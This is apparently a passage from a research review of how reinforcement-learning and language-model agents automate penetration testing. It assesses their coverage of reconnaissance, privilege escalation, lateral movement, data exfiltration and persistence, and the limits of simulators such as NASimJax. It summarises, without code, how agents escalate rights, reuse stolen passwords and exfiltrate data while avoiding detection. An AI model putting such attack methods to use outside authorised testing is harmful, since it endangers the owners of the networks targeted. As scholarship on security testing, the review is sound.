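The gap that reviewers describe in post-exploitation mostly doesn't apply to language-model agents. These agents have moved through entire test networks of working machines, whereas Zhou and colleagues' 150 hosts existed only as data in a simulator. Another test, listed by He and colleagues, took place inside a real company's network. It assumed the first break-in had already happened, and the agent went on to collect credentials and move between hosts.

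There is much less evidence for the beginning and end of a test. *APT-Agent* received its target's address, AISI's agents started with access to the network, and Lin and colleagues gave every contestant a list of subnetworks and a student account. None of these experiments measured how well an agent gathers information from public sources. That work may well be valuable, since the professional who won on the university network had done a lot of outside reconnaissance before the official start. Persistence is also largely untested, and nobody in these experiments graded a full report.

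When a language model that wasn't trained for security tasks copies a file or takes over a network, its success comes from general training and the software around it, not from rewards in a network simulator. Such successes don't show that small policies can learn the missing phases. The gap in simulator-based research therefore remains, although it matters less to a client who can use a different kind of agent.

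Language models trained by reinforcement learning are harder to classify. PrivEx-LLM is literally a reinforcement learning agent, and it specialises in privilege escalation, a post-exploitation step. Curtis and Eisty could hardly have considered such systems, since they found only four papers on language models of any kind. A new count that included them would show more work on privilege escalation, but *Pentest-R1* and PrivEx-LLM give no reason to expect the same for persistence or for reconnaissance from public sources.

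## Whether simulated scanning counts as reconnaissance

Curtis and Eisty say that researchers neglect reconnaissance. Whether they are right depends partly on whether an agent's scans count. Scanning is part of reconnaissance, but simulators make it unusually easy, and some systems said to automate reconnaissance use reinforcement learning only for the attack that follows.

### Definitions that include scanning

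*Exposing Surveillance Detection Routes via Reinforcement Learning, Attack Graphs, and Cyber Terrain* (Huang, Cody and colleagues, 2022) uses the definition of reconnaissance from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK defines it as actively or passively gathering information that can support targeting. Scanning is active gathering, so it qualifies. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a study of language models in penetration testing, also classifies network scans as reconnaissance under ATT&CK. Simon and colleagues (2025), in their list of phases, describe the purpose of reconnaissance as discovering hosts and services.

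It is less clear how late in an attack a scan can still count as reconnaissance. In the ten-step example attack on the accounting firm, the agent scans three times before the first break-in and four times after it. NASimJax would class all seven scans as reconnaissance. But ATT&CK has a separate category for discovery, and a reviewer could reasonably put the four later scans there.

Some researchers use "reconnaissance" much more broadly. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) describes a simulated agent that is still chaining "reconnaissance actions" at step 959 of an episode. The agent uncovers the network through local exploits as well as remote scans. If an exploit counts as reconnaissance whenever it reveals a new host, the label covers much of a simulated attack.

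Curtis and Eisty evidently mean something narrower by reconnaissance. For future work, they suggest using language processing and visual analysis to build an early profile of a system, and scanning in a simulator involves neither.

### What a simulated scan leaves out

A service scan in NASimJax returns a 1 or 0 for each service in the simulator. Simon and colleagues explain that the simulator includes only vulnerable services and processes, not all of a host's software. A real scan may list dozens of programs, and the tester then has to work out which of them have weaknesses. In NASimJax, the scan result already identifies them. By the researchers' own 2025 list of phases, the scan therefore covers both reconnaissance and vulnerability scanning.

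The answers are also very short. With two operating systems, three services and three processes, a host can have only

2 × 2³ × 2³ = 128

configurations. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to describe everything the agent could learn about its software. If the host has no weaknesses, the scans return only zeros and the agent can move on at once. A human tester could spend hours on the same host and still not be sure.

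When a NASimJax scan fails, the agent receives a failure signal, not a plausible wrong answer. *DYNAS* is an exception among simulators in allowing for scan errors. Scans of real machines return less complete results. In an example from the documentation of *Deep Exploit*, a tool that attacks real servers, a scanner finds nine services on a practice machine but can't identify the version of four.

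The table compares NASimJax with a test of the imaginary accounting firm.

| What the attacker needs to know | In NASimJax | At the accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines belong to the target | All hosts in the simulation | Some addresses may belong to a hosting company |
| Which machines exist | A scan reveals them | Some may not respond |
| What is vulnerable | A scan lists it correctly | The tester has to work it out from incomplete results |
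| Who works there | Nothing to find | Names and roles may help with a later step |
| What is public | Nothing to find | The firm's web pages, for example |

The first row matters most for safety, because a tester who misjudges the scope may attack a stranger's machine. The agent in NASimJax never has to judge the scope, since every host in the simulation is a legitimate target. The table also lists people. Becker and colleagues note that a client may include its staff in the scope of a test, so that testers can try to deceive them, but leave this out of their own experiments.

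Simulated scanning keeps some of the difficulty of the real task. The number of reachable hosts varies between NASimJax networks, so the agent has to find out how large each network is. Simon and colleagues argue that their model preserves what makes penetration testing hard for reinforcement learning, including long attacks, many possible actions and hidden information. This defence is fair for choosing when and where to scan, but it doesn't apply to interpreting the results, because the simulated scans return nothing that needs interpretation.

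### An agent for mapping the network

*The Proposal of Double Agent Architecture using Actor-critic Algorithm for Penetration Testing* (Nguyen, Teerakanok and colleagues, 2021) uses two agents, mainly to handle large networks. A "structuring agent" learns the network's structure, and an "exploiting agent" picks the attack on a single host.

The structuring agent and the exploiting agent each do some of the scanning. The structuring agent observes which hosts it can reach and which it has captured, but not what services they run. It can scan a subnetwork, scan a host or choose a host. When it chooses a host, the exploiting agent takes over and, based on what is known about the host's services, either scans for more information or attacks.

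With S subnetworks, H hosts and E exploitable services, a single agent would have S + H + H × E actions. For 20 subnetworks, 1,024 hosts and 100 services, this gives

20 + 1,024 + 102,400 = 103,444

The structuring agent has only S + 2H = 2,068 actions, however many services there are.

The structuring agent also receives the exploiting agent's reward, but less directly than Simon and Mees' summary suggests. It receives the sum of both agents' rewards only when it chooses a host. The immediate reward for a scan is a small bonus if the scan changes what the agent knows, minus the cost of the action. A successful attack therefore directly reinforces the choice of host, but reinforces earlier scans only through the discounted return.

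After 10,000 training episodes, the two agents captured 81% of the sensitive hosts on a simulated network of 1,024 hosts with five services. A single agent that searched among similar actions captured none. On a network of 50 hosts, after 1,000 episodes, the single agent captured 99% and the two agents captured 70%. The two-agent design clearly helps on large networks, but it is much less clear that the structuring agent learned reconnaissance.

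Nguyen and colleagues measured only the rewards and the share of sensitive hosts captured, not how complete the agent's map was or how quickly the agent built it. They also gave the agent the number of subnetworks and the total number of hosts in advance.

The agent also had little need to be selective, because it could scan everything and still have a good chance of success. Each episode allowed up to 2 × (S + 2H) actions, or 4,136 on the largest network. Scanning every subnetwork and every host once takes 1,044 actions, which leaves about three attacks per host. According to Curtis and Eisty, AlMajali and colleagues criticize many reinforcement learning systems for exploring exhaustively, which creates traffic that may alert defenders, whereas human testers probe more discreetly.

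Nguyen and colleagues also present it as an advantage that one can retrain the structuring agent alone if the network's structure changes. But the need to retrain it suggests that the agent learns the layout of a particular network, since an agent that had learned how to map networks in general should need less retraining.

### Rewarding information directly

Huang and colleagues adapted the double-agent design for a task where the goal is to gather information. Their agent has to find every service on a target host while avoiding defences. It earns 100 points for doing so, plus 1 point for each service it finds on any host. Penalties range from 1 for scanning an ordinary service to 6 for attacking an authentication service. To represent more cautious attackers, they multiply these penalties by a scale factor.

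The agent first explores for several episodes without learning, to find where scanning brings a positive reward. For example, a scan that finds four services at a penalty of 1 gains 3 points at scale 1 and 1 point at scale 3, but loses 1 point at scale 5. The host with the highest scanning reward in each subnetwork becomes an additional goal if that reward is positive. The agent then trains to find a good route to all its goals.

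| Penalty scale | Services found with the target in subnetwork 3 | Services found with the target in subnetwork 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 | 207 |
| 3 | 166 | 166 |
| 5 | 102 | 134 |
| 11 | 72 | 104 |

The most cautious agent in the table found between a third and a half as many services as the least cautious one. Huang and colleagues compare the most cautious agent to an experienced attacker who has time to observe and much to lose from being caught. The comparison is reasonable, but the pattern follows largely from the penalties they chose, and they tested only one simulated network.

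This is still the clearest case here of an agent that researchers both reward and score for gathering information, but what it does may not count as reconnaissance. It starts on a host it already controls and must take over at least one more high-risk host to reach its target. Under most phase lists, this would count as discovery and lateral movement after a break-in. Huang and colleagues planned to add information from outside the network in later work.

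The agent in *Mind the Gap* (2024) also earns a reward for gathering information. It starts with no knowledge of its single target host and can choose among several scanning tools and exploits. It earns 100 points for information such as the operating system or the running services, and 1,000 for compromising the host. The reward for information is therefore a tenth of the reward for success, compared with a fiftieth for each new host in NASimJax. The agent could learn from these rewards which scan to run before which exploit, but its list of scans is fixed and its target is given.

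### Tools that identify real software

*Deep Exploit*, by Isao Takaesu, gathers information from real servers, so it has to deal with some of the ambiguity that simulators remove. Besides running a conventional scanner, it looks for default files that reveal particular web programs and examines the text of the server's responses. It uses fixed text patterns to find obvious clues and a naive Bayes classifier to look for subtler ones.

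Naive Bayes is a simple statistical method that treats each clue as independent evidence:

P(program | clues) ∝ P(program) × P(clue 1 | program) × P(clue 2 | program) × …

Suppose that 10% of servers run a certain program. One clue appears on 80% of the servers that run it and 5% of the others, and a second clue appears on 50% and 5%, respectively. If a server shows both clues, the weight for running the program is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, and the weight for not running it is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00225. The probability that the server runs the program is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.00225), or about 95%.

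The classifier learned these associations from examples in advance. Reinforcement learning is used only afterwards, when an A3C agent receives the operating system and the program's name and version, then picks a payload (the code that an exploit delivers). In training, this agent launches more than 10,000 exploits against practice servers and learns from the results. Its rewards improve how it chooses payloads, but not how software is identified.

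*Hacking Neural Networks* (Kissner, 2019) states that Deep Exploit uses machine learning for both information gathering and exploitation. This is correct, but readers could easily misread it to mean that the reinforcement learning agent learned both.

The same caution applies to Van Hoang and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automating Penetration Testing in Reconnaissance and Exploitation Phase*. According to the abstract, the A3C agent learns to choose the exact payload for an available vulnerability. The abstract lists information gathering as one of the tool's three functions, beside exploitation and reporting, but doesn't describe it as something the agent learned. In this respect the system closely resembles Deep Exploit. Curtis and Eisty describe it rather differently, as a system that observes human testers' repetitive tasks and automates them.

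Both tools cover reconnaissance if a reviewer counts everything they do, but if the reviewer counts only what reinforcement learning contributed, the published descriptions support only exploitation.

### Why reconnaissance gets less attention

None of these researchers set out to explain why there is so little work on reconnaissance. Some state difficulties that could explain it, and other explanations have to be inferred from how they built their systems.

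Simon and Mees note that learning to scan is difficult because discovery brings no large immediate reward. Discounting adds to the difficulty. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Nguyen and colleagues used, a reward that arrives 100 steps after a scan is worth 37% of its full value, and one that arrives 1,000 steps later is worth less than 0.01%. But designers can add rewards for information, as several have done, so delay is probably not the main obstacle to learning to scan. It may be a bigger obstacle to learning to use public sources, because an employee's name is harder to value in advance than a discovered service.

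Zennaro and Erdődi (2020) describe another difficulty in *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, which studies simplified hacking competition tasks. They identify discovering the structure of the problem as a challenge specific to penetration testing, and conclude that success may depend on balancing learning from scratch against prior knowledge. Prior knowledge makes the agent's task easier but leaves it less to discover. It is a fairly safe inference that many designers have avoided the problem of reconnaissance by giving agents information they would otherwise have to find.

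Good scanners may also reduce interest in reconnaissance research. Nguyen and colleagues state that current tools usually help experts scan for vulnerabilities but not exploit them, which gives researchers a reason to work on exploitation. Jaganathan, Latha and Dharanikota, in *Design and analysis of reinforcement learning models for automated penetration testing*, take their network data from a scanner and use reinforcement learning to find and rank vulnerable paths. Neither group says that good scanners explain why there is little work on reconnaissance, so this is an inference.

 

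Simon and Mees point out, however, that a tester using a scanner still has to choose the type of scan, its target and its settings.

The remaining explanations are entirely inferred. One is that the usual kind of agent needs an observation of fixed length, such as a row of 1s and 0s, so open-ended text such as a firm's web pages doesn't suit it. Deep Exploit gets around this by reducing a web page to the name of a program and discarding the rest. Curtis and Eisty's call for language processing is consistent with this explanation, although they don't make the argument themselves. Language-model agents don't have this restriction. The reconnaissance agent in *PentestAgent* (2024), for example, writes a summary of what it finds.

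People and public information are also hard to simulate. A simulator of the accounting firm would need invented staff, web pages and records that fit together and sometimes contain useful clues to the network. Simon and colleagues list what they deliberately left out of NASimJax, including defenders, persistence and data exfiltration. Public sources are not on the list, which suggests that Simon and colleagues didn't regard them as part of the task. Curtis and Eisty found one study on the human side of testing, in which Soares and colleagues generate realistic fake identities and documents for social engineering, but it relies on synthetic media and not on an agent that learns in a simulated organisation.

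### Evidence that would decide the question

No experiment can settle what the word "reconnaissance" should mean. Experiments could show whether agents have learned anything that would be useful for it.

The most direct test would score the agent's map of an unfamiliar network against the truth. Two standard measures are recall, the share of existing services the agent finds, and precision, the share of its reported services that exist. If a network has 100 services and an agent reports 80, of which 72 are real, its recall is 72% and its precision is 90%. Precision means little in a simulator whose scans are always right, so the test would need realistic scan errors. Solve rates can't replace these measures. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their solve rates measure whether an agent completes the task, but not how efficiently or stealthily it does so.

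The agent would also need to be compared with a baseline, such as an ordinary scanner that checks every host in a fixed order. If the agent found as much with far fewer probes, it would have learned something about where to look. If replacing its choice of scans with the fixed order didn't change its results, it would have learned something other than where to scan, probably which attacks to choose.

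Neither test would measure how well an agent uses public sources or stays in scope. To measure these, researchers would need a test organisation with its own web pages and staff, and some nearby machines that belong to someone else. They could then count how many of the organisation's machines an agent identifies and how often it touches one that is out of scope. Good results on both measures would be strong evidence against the claim that agents neglect reconnaissance, while success at scanning alone would not refute most of it.

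## How much of post-exploitation agents have learned

Post-exploitation covers activities that have little in common, so researchers may study one closely and neglect another. The main ones are privilege escalation, lateral movement, persistence, data exfiltration and clean-up, in which a criminal removes traces of the attack or an authorised tester undoes any changes. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, adds defence evasion and password theft to its list but leaves out clean-up.

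Researchers have trained agents for privilege escalation and lateral movement and tested some of them on real machines. There are a few simulations of exfiltration, hardly any work on persistence, and apparently none on clean-up.

### Privilege escalation

Kujanpää, Victor and Ilin (2021), in *Automating Privilege Escalation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that starts with an ordinary user's rights on a Windows 7 machine and no other information about it. Each episode used a newly generated simulated machine with one of 12 kinds of weakness, such as a stored administrator password or a program file that ordinary users can overwrite. The machines could also contain decoys, such as a faulty service that was useless to the agent because it ran without higher rights.

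The agent chooses among 38 actions. Some gather information, for example by listing services or checking file permissions, and others prepare or carry out the escalation. The agent's state has 27 variables for the machine as a whole, 11 for each service and more for other components, which can add up to thousands. Most of these variables are "true", "false" or "unknown". Because the number of services varies, the neural network evaluates each one separately and then follows the policy for the one it rates highest.

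The agent receives a reward of 1 for gaining higher privileges and 0 for every other step, so only discounting encourages it to finish quickly. Rewards this rare often make learning impossible, but here even an untrained agent succeeded after about 200 actions on average, well within the limit of 1,000. After about 30,000 episodes, the average had fallen to slightly more than 11 actions.

The researchers then ran the trained agent on a virtual machine with the actual Windows 7 operating system, where it exploited all 12 kinds of weakness. The table compares it with other ways of choosing actions. (The rows that involve chance come from simulation.)

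| Way of choosing actions | Average number of actions |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the machine and its weakness | 5.9 |
| Fixed rules written by an expert | 10.7 |
| Trained agent, always taking the most probable action | 12.0 |
| Trained agent, choosing at random according to its probabilities | 12.6 |
| Random choice | 173.0 |

This is good evidence that the agent learned privilege escalation as a sequence of dependent steps, whereas in NASimJax escalation is a single action. But the agent only came close to rules that an expert could already write down, and Kujanpää and colleagues concede that a script could do the same. They expect learning to be more useful when there are more weaknesses or the system detects attacks, but they tested neither.

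The researchers also gave the agent some help on the virtual machine. The connection blocked some of its checks, so they ran these through a second connection with administrator rights. They argue that a real attacker would not face this restriction. They also supplied the result of one scan by hand because their scanning tool had missed a file.

*Raijū* (Pham, Do Hoang and colleagues, 2023) gives its agent 99 actions, each a ready-made attack module. Of these, 95 escalate privileges (23 on Windows and 72 on Linux), two collect stored password data and two attack neighbouring machines. The agent sees only 11 features of the machine, such as the operating system and whether the current account has administrator rights, which is much less detail than in the Windows 7 study. As a result, it mainly learns which module tends to work on which kind of machine.

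Pham and colleagues report in their abstract that the agents succeeded in over 84% of attacks, in under 55 steps. They tested the agents in four small environments, each with one compromised machine and two to four neighbours. In two of them, an agent that chose actions at random also escalated its privileges in every test, within a limit of 200 actions, so a high success rate there is not evidence of learning. In the other two, the agent trained with A2C (a close relative of A3C) needed about a fifth as many steps as the random agent, which is better evidence of learning.

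### Lateral movement

Kujanpää and colleagues object that Deep Exploit treats lateral movement as a repeat of the initial break-in. NASimJax does the same. Human attackers often reach the next machine by using something they found on the previous one, such as the password that let the testers into the accounting firm's staff computer. An agent that never does this has learned only part of lateral movement.

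Maeda and Mimura (2021), in *Automating post-exploitation with deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to move through a Windows domain, a network in which a server called the domain controller manages everyone's accounts. An attacker with administrator rights on that server controls most of the network. The agents chose among modules of an existing post-exploitation tool, and each agent's state consisted of ten parameters, including the type of account it had compromised. Maeda and Mimura compared A2C, Q-learning and SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that updates its estimates from the action the agent actually takes next. A2C gained reward most efficiently, and the A2C agent obtained administrator rights on the domain controller of a test network.

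According to Simon and Mees, this test network had only three machines, the domain controller and two PCs, and the agent trained in a synthetic environment because no other training environment was available at the time. That environment varied through small random changes to the probabilities of success, which Kujanpää and colleagues consider less realistic than generating a new configuration for each episode. The result shows that a learned policy can take over a real domain, but three machines are too few to show that it can navigate a company network.

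Pham and colleagues set a stricter standard for lateral movement, counting a test as a success only if the agent captured every neighbouring machine. With A2C, success depended heavily on when training stopped. An agent trained for 2,000 episodes succeeded in over 70 of 100 tests, while one trained for 8,000 never did. PPO improved with longer training. The agent had to repeat so many attempts at lateral movement that the researchers didn't average the number of steps, so the "under 55 steps" in the abstract can't include it.

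In the study by Becker and colleagues, the post-exploitation scenario uses a network of two machines. One runs a vulnerable service, and the other accepts only a valid password. After breaking into the first machine, the agent can recover a badly protected password that also works on the second. NASim had no way to represent passwords, so the researchers added support for them. The shortest solution takes six actions.

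| Method | Variants solved, out of 24 | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree from an existing testing tool | 24 | 23.5 |
| Q-learning | 16 | 10.5, on solved variants only |
| A3C, trained on this scenario | 24 | 13.5 |
| A3C, trained on three scenarios | 24 | 21.5 |

The A3C agent learned to use what it had found, and when it trained on this scenario alone, it needed far fewer actions than the decision tree. But the task is very small. The 24 variants differ only in the order of the hosts, and because two of the four positions are empty, only 12 are distinct. The first exploit also gives the agent full rights, so the scenario doesn't include privilege escalation.

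*Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents (2023)* describes a more realistic setting, an emulated network of mostly Windows machines with a domain controller. The agent's actions are based on ATT&CK techniques, and it carries them out through a platform that human testers also use. An episode lasts up to 80 actions.

### CyberBattleSim

Microsoft's CyberBattleSim makes it harder to assess the claim that agents neglect post-exploitation. Simon and Mees describe a simulator that represents a network as nodes in a fixed layout with planted vulnerabilities. Each node has services, firewall settings and a privilege level. The agent sees only part of the network and tries to take over some of it, while a simulated, partly random defender tries to detect and contain the attack. Becker and colleagues note that CyberBattleSim also handles credentials, which the original NASim did not. An agent can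 therefore use a password from one node to enter another, as in their own scenario.

CyberBattleSim focuses on what happens after a breach, so nearly everything an agent learns in it is post-exploitation by the usual definition. But researchers may use it to study something else. For example, Simon and Mees describe an agent that learned in it partly from human demonstrations, in an experiment that measured how quickly the agent learned to ignore honeypots. A reviewer using Curtis and Eisty's scheme could easily count such a study under discovery, although the whole attack takes place after the break-in.

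CyberBattleSim studies, however, mostly concern lateral movement, because the agent's usual goal is to take control of more nodes. The simulator also represents each node in far less detail than the Windows 7 study represents a single machine, so not every CyberBattleSim study is evidence that agents can handle post-exploitation in general. These studies weaken the claim that researchers neglect what follows a breach, but they do not fill the gap in work on persistence and clean-up.

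### Data exfiltration

Published work on exfiltration starts with finding a way out of the network. In *Discovering Exfiltration Paths Using Reinforcement Learning with Attack Graphs* (Cody, Rahman and colleagues, 2022), the attacker has already stolen data and controls a host deep inside a simulated network of 26 hosts in nine subnetworks. The agent earns 100 points for gaining full rights on any of the three other hosts that connect directly to the Internet.

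The agent loses 1 to 6 points for each scan or exploit, a penalty that represents the risk of detection, as in the study by Huang and colleagues. After the agent finds the best exit, the method removes it and runs again, which gives human testers a ranked list of routes.

No data moves in this simulation. The agent uses the same scans, exploits and privilege escalations as an agent breaking in, and only its starting point and goal differ. Its task could equally be called lateral movement towards an exit. Cody and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully automate exfiltration.

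*Enhancing Exfiltration Path Analysis Using Reinforcement Learning* (Rishu, Kakkar and colleagues, 2023) added the data transfer itself. The agent must send 10,000 megabytes out of the network. It can scan, exploit, upload at one of two speeds, or wait. Its state includes how much data remains and how long ago it compromised the host. Simulated firewalls cut the host off if the transfers become too large or last too long, and the agent then loses the rewards it earned there. Finishing the transfer earns a bonus of 10,000 points, compared with 1,000 for discovering or exploiting a host.

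On a network of 56 hosts, the trained agent took 389 steps on average. On a second network of 1,444 hosts, it was usually effective, averaging 670 steps and a reward of 8,252, but it occasionally failed badly. Its worst run there took 9,493 steps and ended with a reward of −51,249. This is the clearest example here of an agent with actions, rewards and test results for exfiltration itself. However, the researchers set fixed limits for the firewall, so the results are weak evidence of whether the agent would escape notice on a monitored network.

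Two other studies cover parts of the same task:

- The attacker in *Catch Me If You Can* (2023) uses Q-learning and has exfiltration as its only goal. Two of its five types of action concern data, one for finding it on a captured host and one for moving it elsewhere. The simulation treats each transfer as a single step, whatever the amount of data.
- O'Brien, Chaudhary and Xu (2022), in *Automated Post-Breach Penetration Testing through Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to explore a compromised network and find sensitive files, which an attacker must do before copying them.

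Cody and colleagues say that the use of reinforcement learning for activities such as exfiltration is under-studied, and Rishu and colleagues say the same a year later. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. But the overlap also gives the claim some support, because it means that one group produced much of the small literature on the subject.

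Even this literature is hard to count by attack phase, because papers describe the same agent differently. Cody and colleagues describe Maeda and Mimura's agent as performing exfiltration, while Kujanpää and colleagues describe it as performing lateral movement. Maeda and Mimura's abstract supports lateral movement, because it reports gaining administrator rights on the domain controller and doesn't mention copying any data.

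### Persistence and clean-up

Several researchers include persistence in their definition of post-exploitation but leave it out of their agents. The simulator used by Becker and colleagues, for example, has no action for it. Pham and colleagues list creating backdoors as part of post-exploitation, but they sort their 99 actions into four groups, none of which is for persistence.

A simulation described by PNNL (2023), a US government laboratory, includes persistence, collection and exfiltration as stages of the attack. But the agents trained by reinforcement learning are the defenders, which choose among 23 ways to stop the attacker. Someone relying on a keyword search could easily count this as work on automated attacks.

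Two recent benchmarks test persistence in language-model agents. In *AgentCyberRange*, some hosts restart periodically during the task, so an agent that hasn't secured a way back in loses its access. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) compares kinds of persistence and finds that agents succeed more often when they can see the effect of their work immediately, for example in a service's log. The models can write the necessary settings, but they struggle when they get no feedback about their mistakes. Additional software around the model helped only a little.

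These results suggest that persistence would also be difficult for a small policy trained in a simulator, because reinforcement learning depends on feedback too. However, they don't show what such a policy could learn.

None of the trained agents described here has an action for clean-up. In the Windows 7 study, the agent can succeed by giving its own account administrator rights, a change that a professional tester would have to reverse afterwards. But the episode ends as soon as the agent has those rights, and the next one starts with a fresh machine, so the changes it leaves behind never affect it.

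### A detailed model of one machine

The planner by Ying and colleagues represents a single Unix machine down to individual files, users and permissions, but it doesn't learn a policy. A script with an ordinary user's rights reads the machine's configuration without changing anything, and the planner then searches for an attack. It has to repeat the search for every new machine, whereas a trained agent can apply what it learned on earlier ones.

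The search combines classical planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences. It tries random continuations from different branches and spends more time on branches that have given good results. At each step, the planner lists only the actions possible in the current state. The system narrows the list further by rotating through three stages: changing permissions, using the effects of that change, and acting towards the goal. On average, this reduced the number of options from 952 to 219.

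The combined method solved 28 of 30 artificial problems, compared with 17 for the planner alone and two for tree search alone. It also solved all five practice machines, taking about 14.5 minutes on average to find the first sequence. Ying and colleagues then ran it on 291 cloud machines with default settings and found nine previously unreported ways to gain higher privileges. This is a stronger result than rediscovering weaknesses that a simulator's designers planted.

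Ying and colleagues also name data exfiltration and lateral movement as possible goals, but they test only privilege escalation, so their system deepens coverage of that task much more than it extends coverage to others.

Their criticism that other models reduce a host to one node with a few attributes applies to NASimJax and to the agent with 99 ready-made attacks, which attacks a real target but describes it with only 11 features. It doesn't apply to the agent by Kujanpää and colleagues, whose state can include thousands of details about one machine. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't require such a simple model of a host, though most researchers use one.

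Simple models make sense, however, because large ones are hard to solve. The combined method solved only 60% of the largest artificial problems, which had 3,000 objects each. A network of 40 machines of that size would have 120,000 objects, even without modelling the connections between them.

### Why the later steps get less attention

Some of the likely reasons appear in the papers, while others are inferences from how researchers built their systems.

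Kujanpää and colleagues explain that a complete attack is a long sequence of interdependent steps, that the number of possible commands is practically infinite, and that even formulating the task as a learning problem can be hard. They say researchers have therefore automated smaller parts, such as the first break-in or lateral movement. Ying and colleagues likewise state that a detailed model of a host creates a huge search space. We can fairly safely infer that this complexity affects persistence and clean-up more than exploitation. A simulator can represent a successful exploit by changing one value, but representing persistence requires tracking what the attacker installed and whether it still works later.

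Researchers also say that real machines are too slow for training. In the Windows 7 study, a single escalation could take more than a minute even with no wasted steps, and each episode needed a newly configured machine. At one minute each, 50,000 episodes would take about 35 days, while in the simulator they took less than two hours. Pham and colleagues had connection errors as well as delays, so they recorded the results of attacks in files and trained their agents on those. They add that resetting the machines would take more time.

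Slowness is the stated reason for training agents on simulations or recordings. It may also explain why post-exploitation gets little coverage, but that is an inference. An agent trained this way can practise an activity only after someone has simulated or recorded it, and few people have done this for exfiltration or persistence. Post-exploitation also tends to alter the machine, so it needs more resets than scanning does.

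The claim that some goals are hard to score is also mostly an inference. A program can check immediately whether an agent has administrator rights, but it can check whether a foothold lasts only after some time has passed. *AgentCyberRange* shows that restarting hosts is a workable test, so persistence can be scored. The amount of data exfiltrated is easy to measure, but its value and the risk of detection are not, and Rishu and colleagues had to choose limits for their simulated firewalls. Scoring clean-up would require a record of the machine before the attack and a decision about which changes matter.

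Some researchers say what they deliberately excluded. Simon and colleagues, for example, list persistence and exfiltration among the omissions from NASimJax. Others study only one activity, which is normal and doesn't mean that they consider the rest unimportant.

Concern about misuse may also play a part. Kujanpää and colleagues did not release their code because it could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but they don't say that such concerns influenced their choice of topic. Professional rules may also discourage work on persistence, though none of these researchers gives that as a reason. Testers are allowed to keep access only under tight restrictions, and they have less use for a hidden foothold than a criminal does.

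## What the simulators leave out

NASimJax leaves out persistence and data exfiltration. Simon and colleagues also deliberately excluded the details of specific vulnerabilities, exploit timing, detection, and any response by defenders. Researchers disagree about whether such omissions are harmless or change what an agent learns.

NASimJax's developers defend its simplifications by arguing that it keeps what makes penetration testing hard for reinforcement learning, such as long attacks and hidden information. Their baseline agents solved fewer than half of the 40-host networks, so the simplified problem is not trivial. They recommend the simulator for studying how agents find attack paths, set priorities under uncertainty and cope with new layouts. They advise against using it to study how exploits work or how defenders behave, and they say it can't show whether an agent would succeed in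 a defended network.

This defence is sound for comparing learning methods, as Simon and colleagues do, but it does little to justify citing a solve rate as evidence about complete penetration tests.

### Every network has a way in

NASimJax guarantees that every network can be solved, even when a training method makes small random changes to a network and reuses it. If a change cuts off the only subnetwork with a sensitive host, the program picks a new target that the agent can reach. Simon and colleagues need this guarantee partly because they divide the agent's rewards by the most it could earn on each network, so that large networks don't dominate training.

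A real penetration test can legitimately end with the testers finding no way in, but an agent in NASimJax has no action for stopping. The planner that Sarraute and colleagues built in 2012 did have one.

The guarantee that every simulated network has an attack path also makes an agent's failures on clients' networks hard to interpret, because its solve rate is measured only on solvable networks. If 30% of clients' networks have no attack path and an agent solves half of the others, it fails on 65% of all networks, and fewer than half of those failures (30 out of 65) occur on networks with no path.

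### Information that goes out of date

Years before NASimJax, *POMDP + Information-Decay* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, 2020), by the creators of NASim, criticised earlier planners for assuming that hosts never change, attackers never lose what they have gained, and nobody defends the network. Game-theoretic studies did include a defender, but they didn't combine this with hidden information and unreliable tools.

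Schwartz and colleagues divide a defender's work into analysis, which changes nothing, and active defence, which undoes something the attacker has done. An attacker notices only the second, so they reduce the defender to one number, d. This is the probability that the defender changes a given property of the network in one step. The chance that the property is still untouched after k steps is

(1 − d)ᵏ

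If a fact the attacker has learned has a 2% chance of changing at each step (d = 0.02), it has an 82% chance of being unchanged after 10 steps and a 36% chance after 50. In NASimJax, d is effectively zero.

The model uses the same d for every property and treats each change as independent, although a real defender who finds one compromised machine will probably check the others. Schwartz and colleagues built one planner that is given d in advance and another that estimates it during the attack. In simulations of two scenarios from earlier studies, both did better than a planner that did not model the defender, and both were more robust than one that modeled the defender with a POMDP.

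The omission probably also affects which phases an agent has any reason to learn. If a network never changes, one correct scan of a host is enough, and the agent can finish discovery and forget about it. If facts go out of date, the agent has a reason to scan again. Persistence depends even more on opposition. Nothing in NASimJax ever takes access away from the agent, so an action that secured its access would only cost it points. Adding the missing actions to an undefended simulator would therefore not be enough to close the gap in coverage. (None of these researchers makes this argument, but it follows from the way the rewards work.)

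Leaving the defender out of a simulator is less serious for some authorised tests, because they aren't real attacks. The client may want a list of weaknesses, not a contest with its security staff, and the staff may know about the test, as they did on the university network that Lin and colleagues used. This doesn't justify leaving out scan errors or changes to the network, which affect every tester.

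### Simulators with defenders

Wang and colleagues distinguish static from dynamic defence. A static defence follows fixed rules, such as a firewall's, and a simulator may represent it just by making attacks less likely to succeed. A dynamic defence has its own actions and responds to what happens. They say static defence is popular because it is simple and reliable, and that much of the research doesn't account for how defenders behave.

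They also separate changes that result from the contest between attacker and defender, such as a technician at the accounting firm reinstalling a computer after an alarm, from changes that would happen anyway, such as staff switching off their computers at six o'clock. CyberBattleSim has a defender that can reinstall infected machines, but its networks don't change on their own. Wang and colleagues consider it suitable only for networks of about 10 to 20 machines.

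Some newer simulators show that active defenders are feasible, though their main purpose seems to be testing defences. *VulnGym* (2026) compares policies for managing vulnerabilities. Its attacker learns by reinforcement learning while a defender repeatedly looks for vulnerabilities and works through a queue of repairs. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) pits several attackers against several defenders, whose information includes false alarms and omits some attacks. An attacker that used breadth-first search, which tries the nearest steps first, never reached a goal against an active defender. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning reached the most goals. Without opposition and with enough time, breadth-first search would reach every reachable goal, so a test without a defender could easily hide the difference between these attackers.

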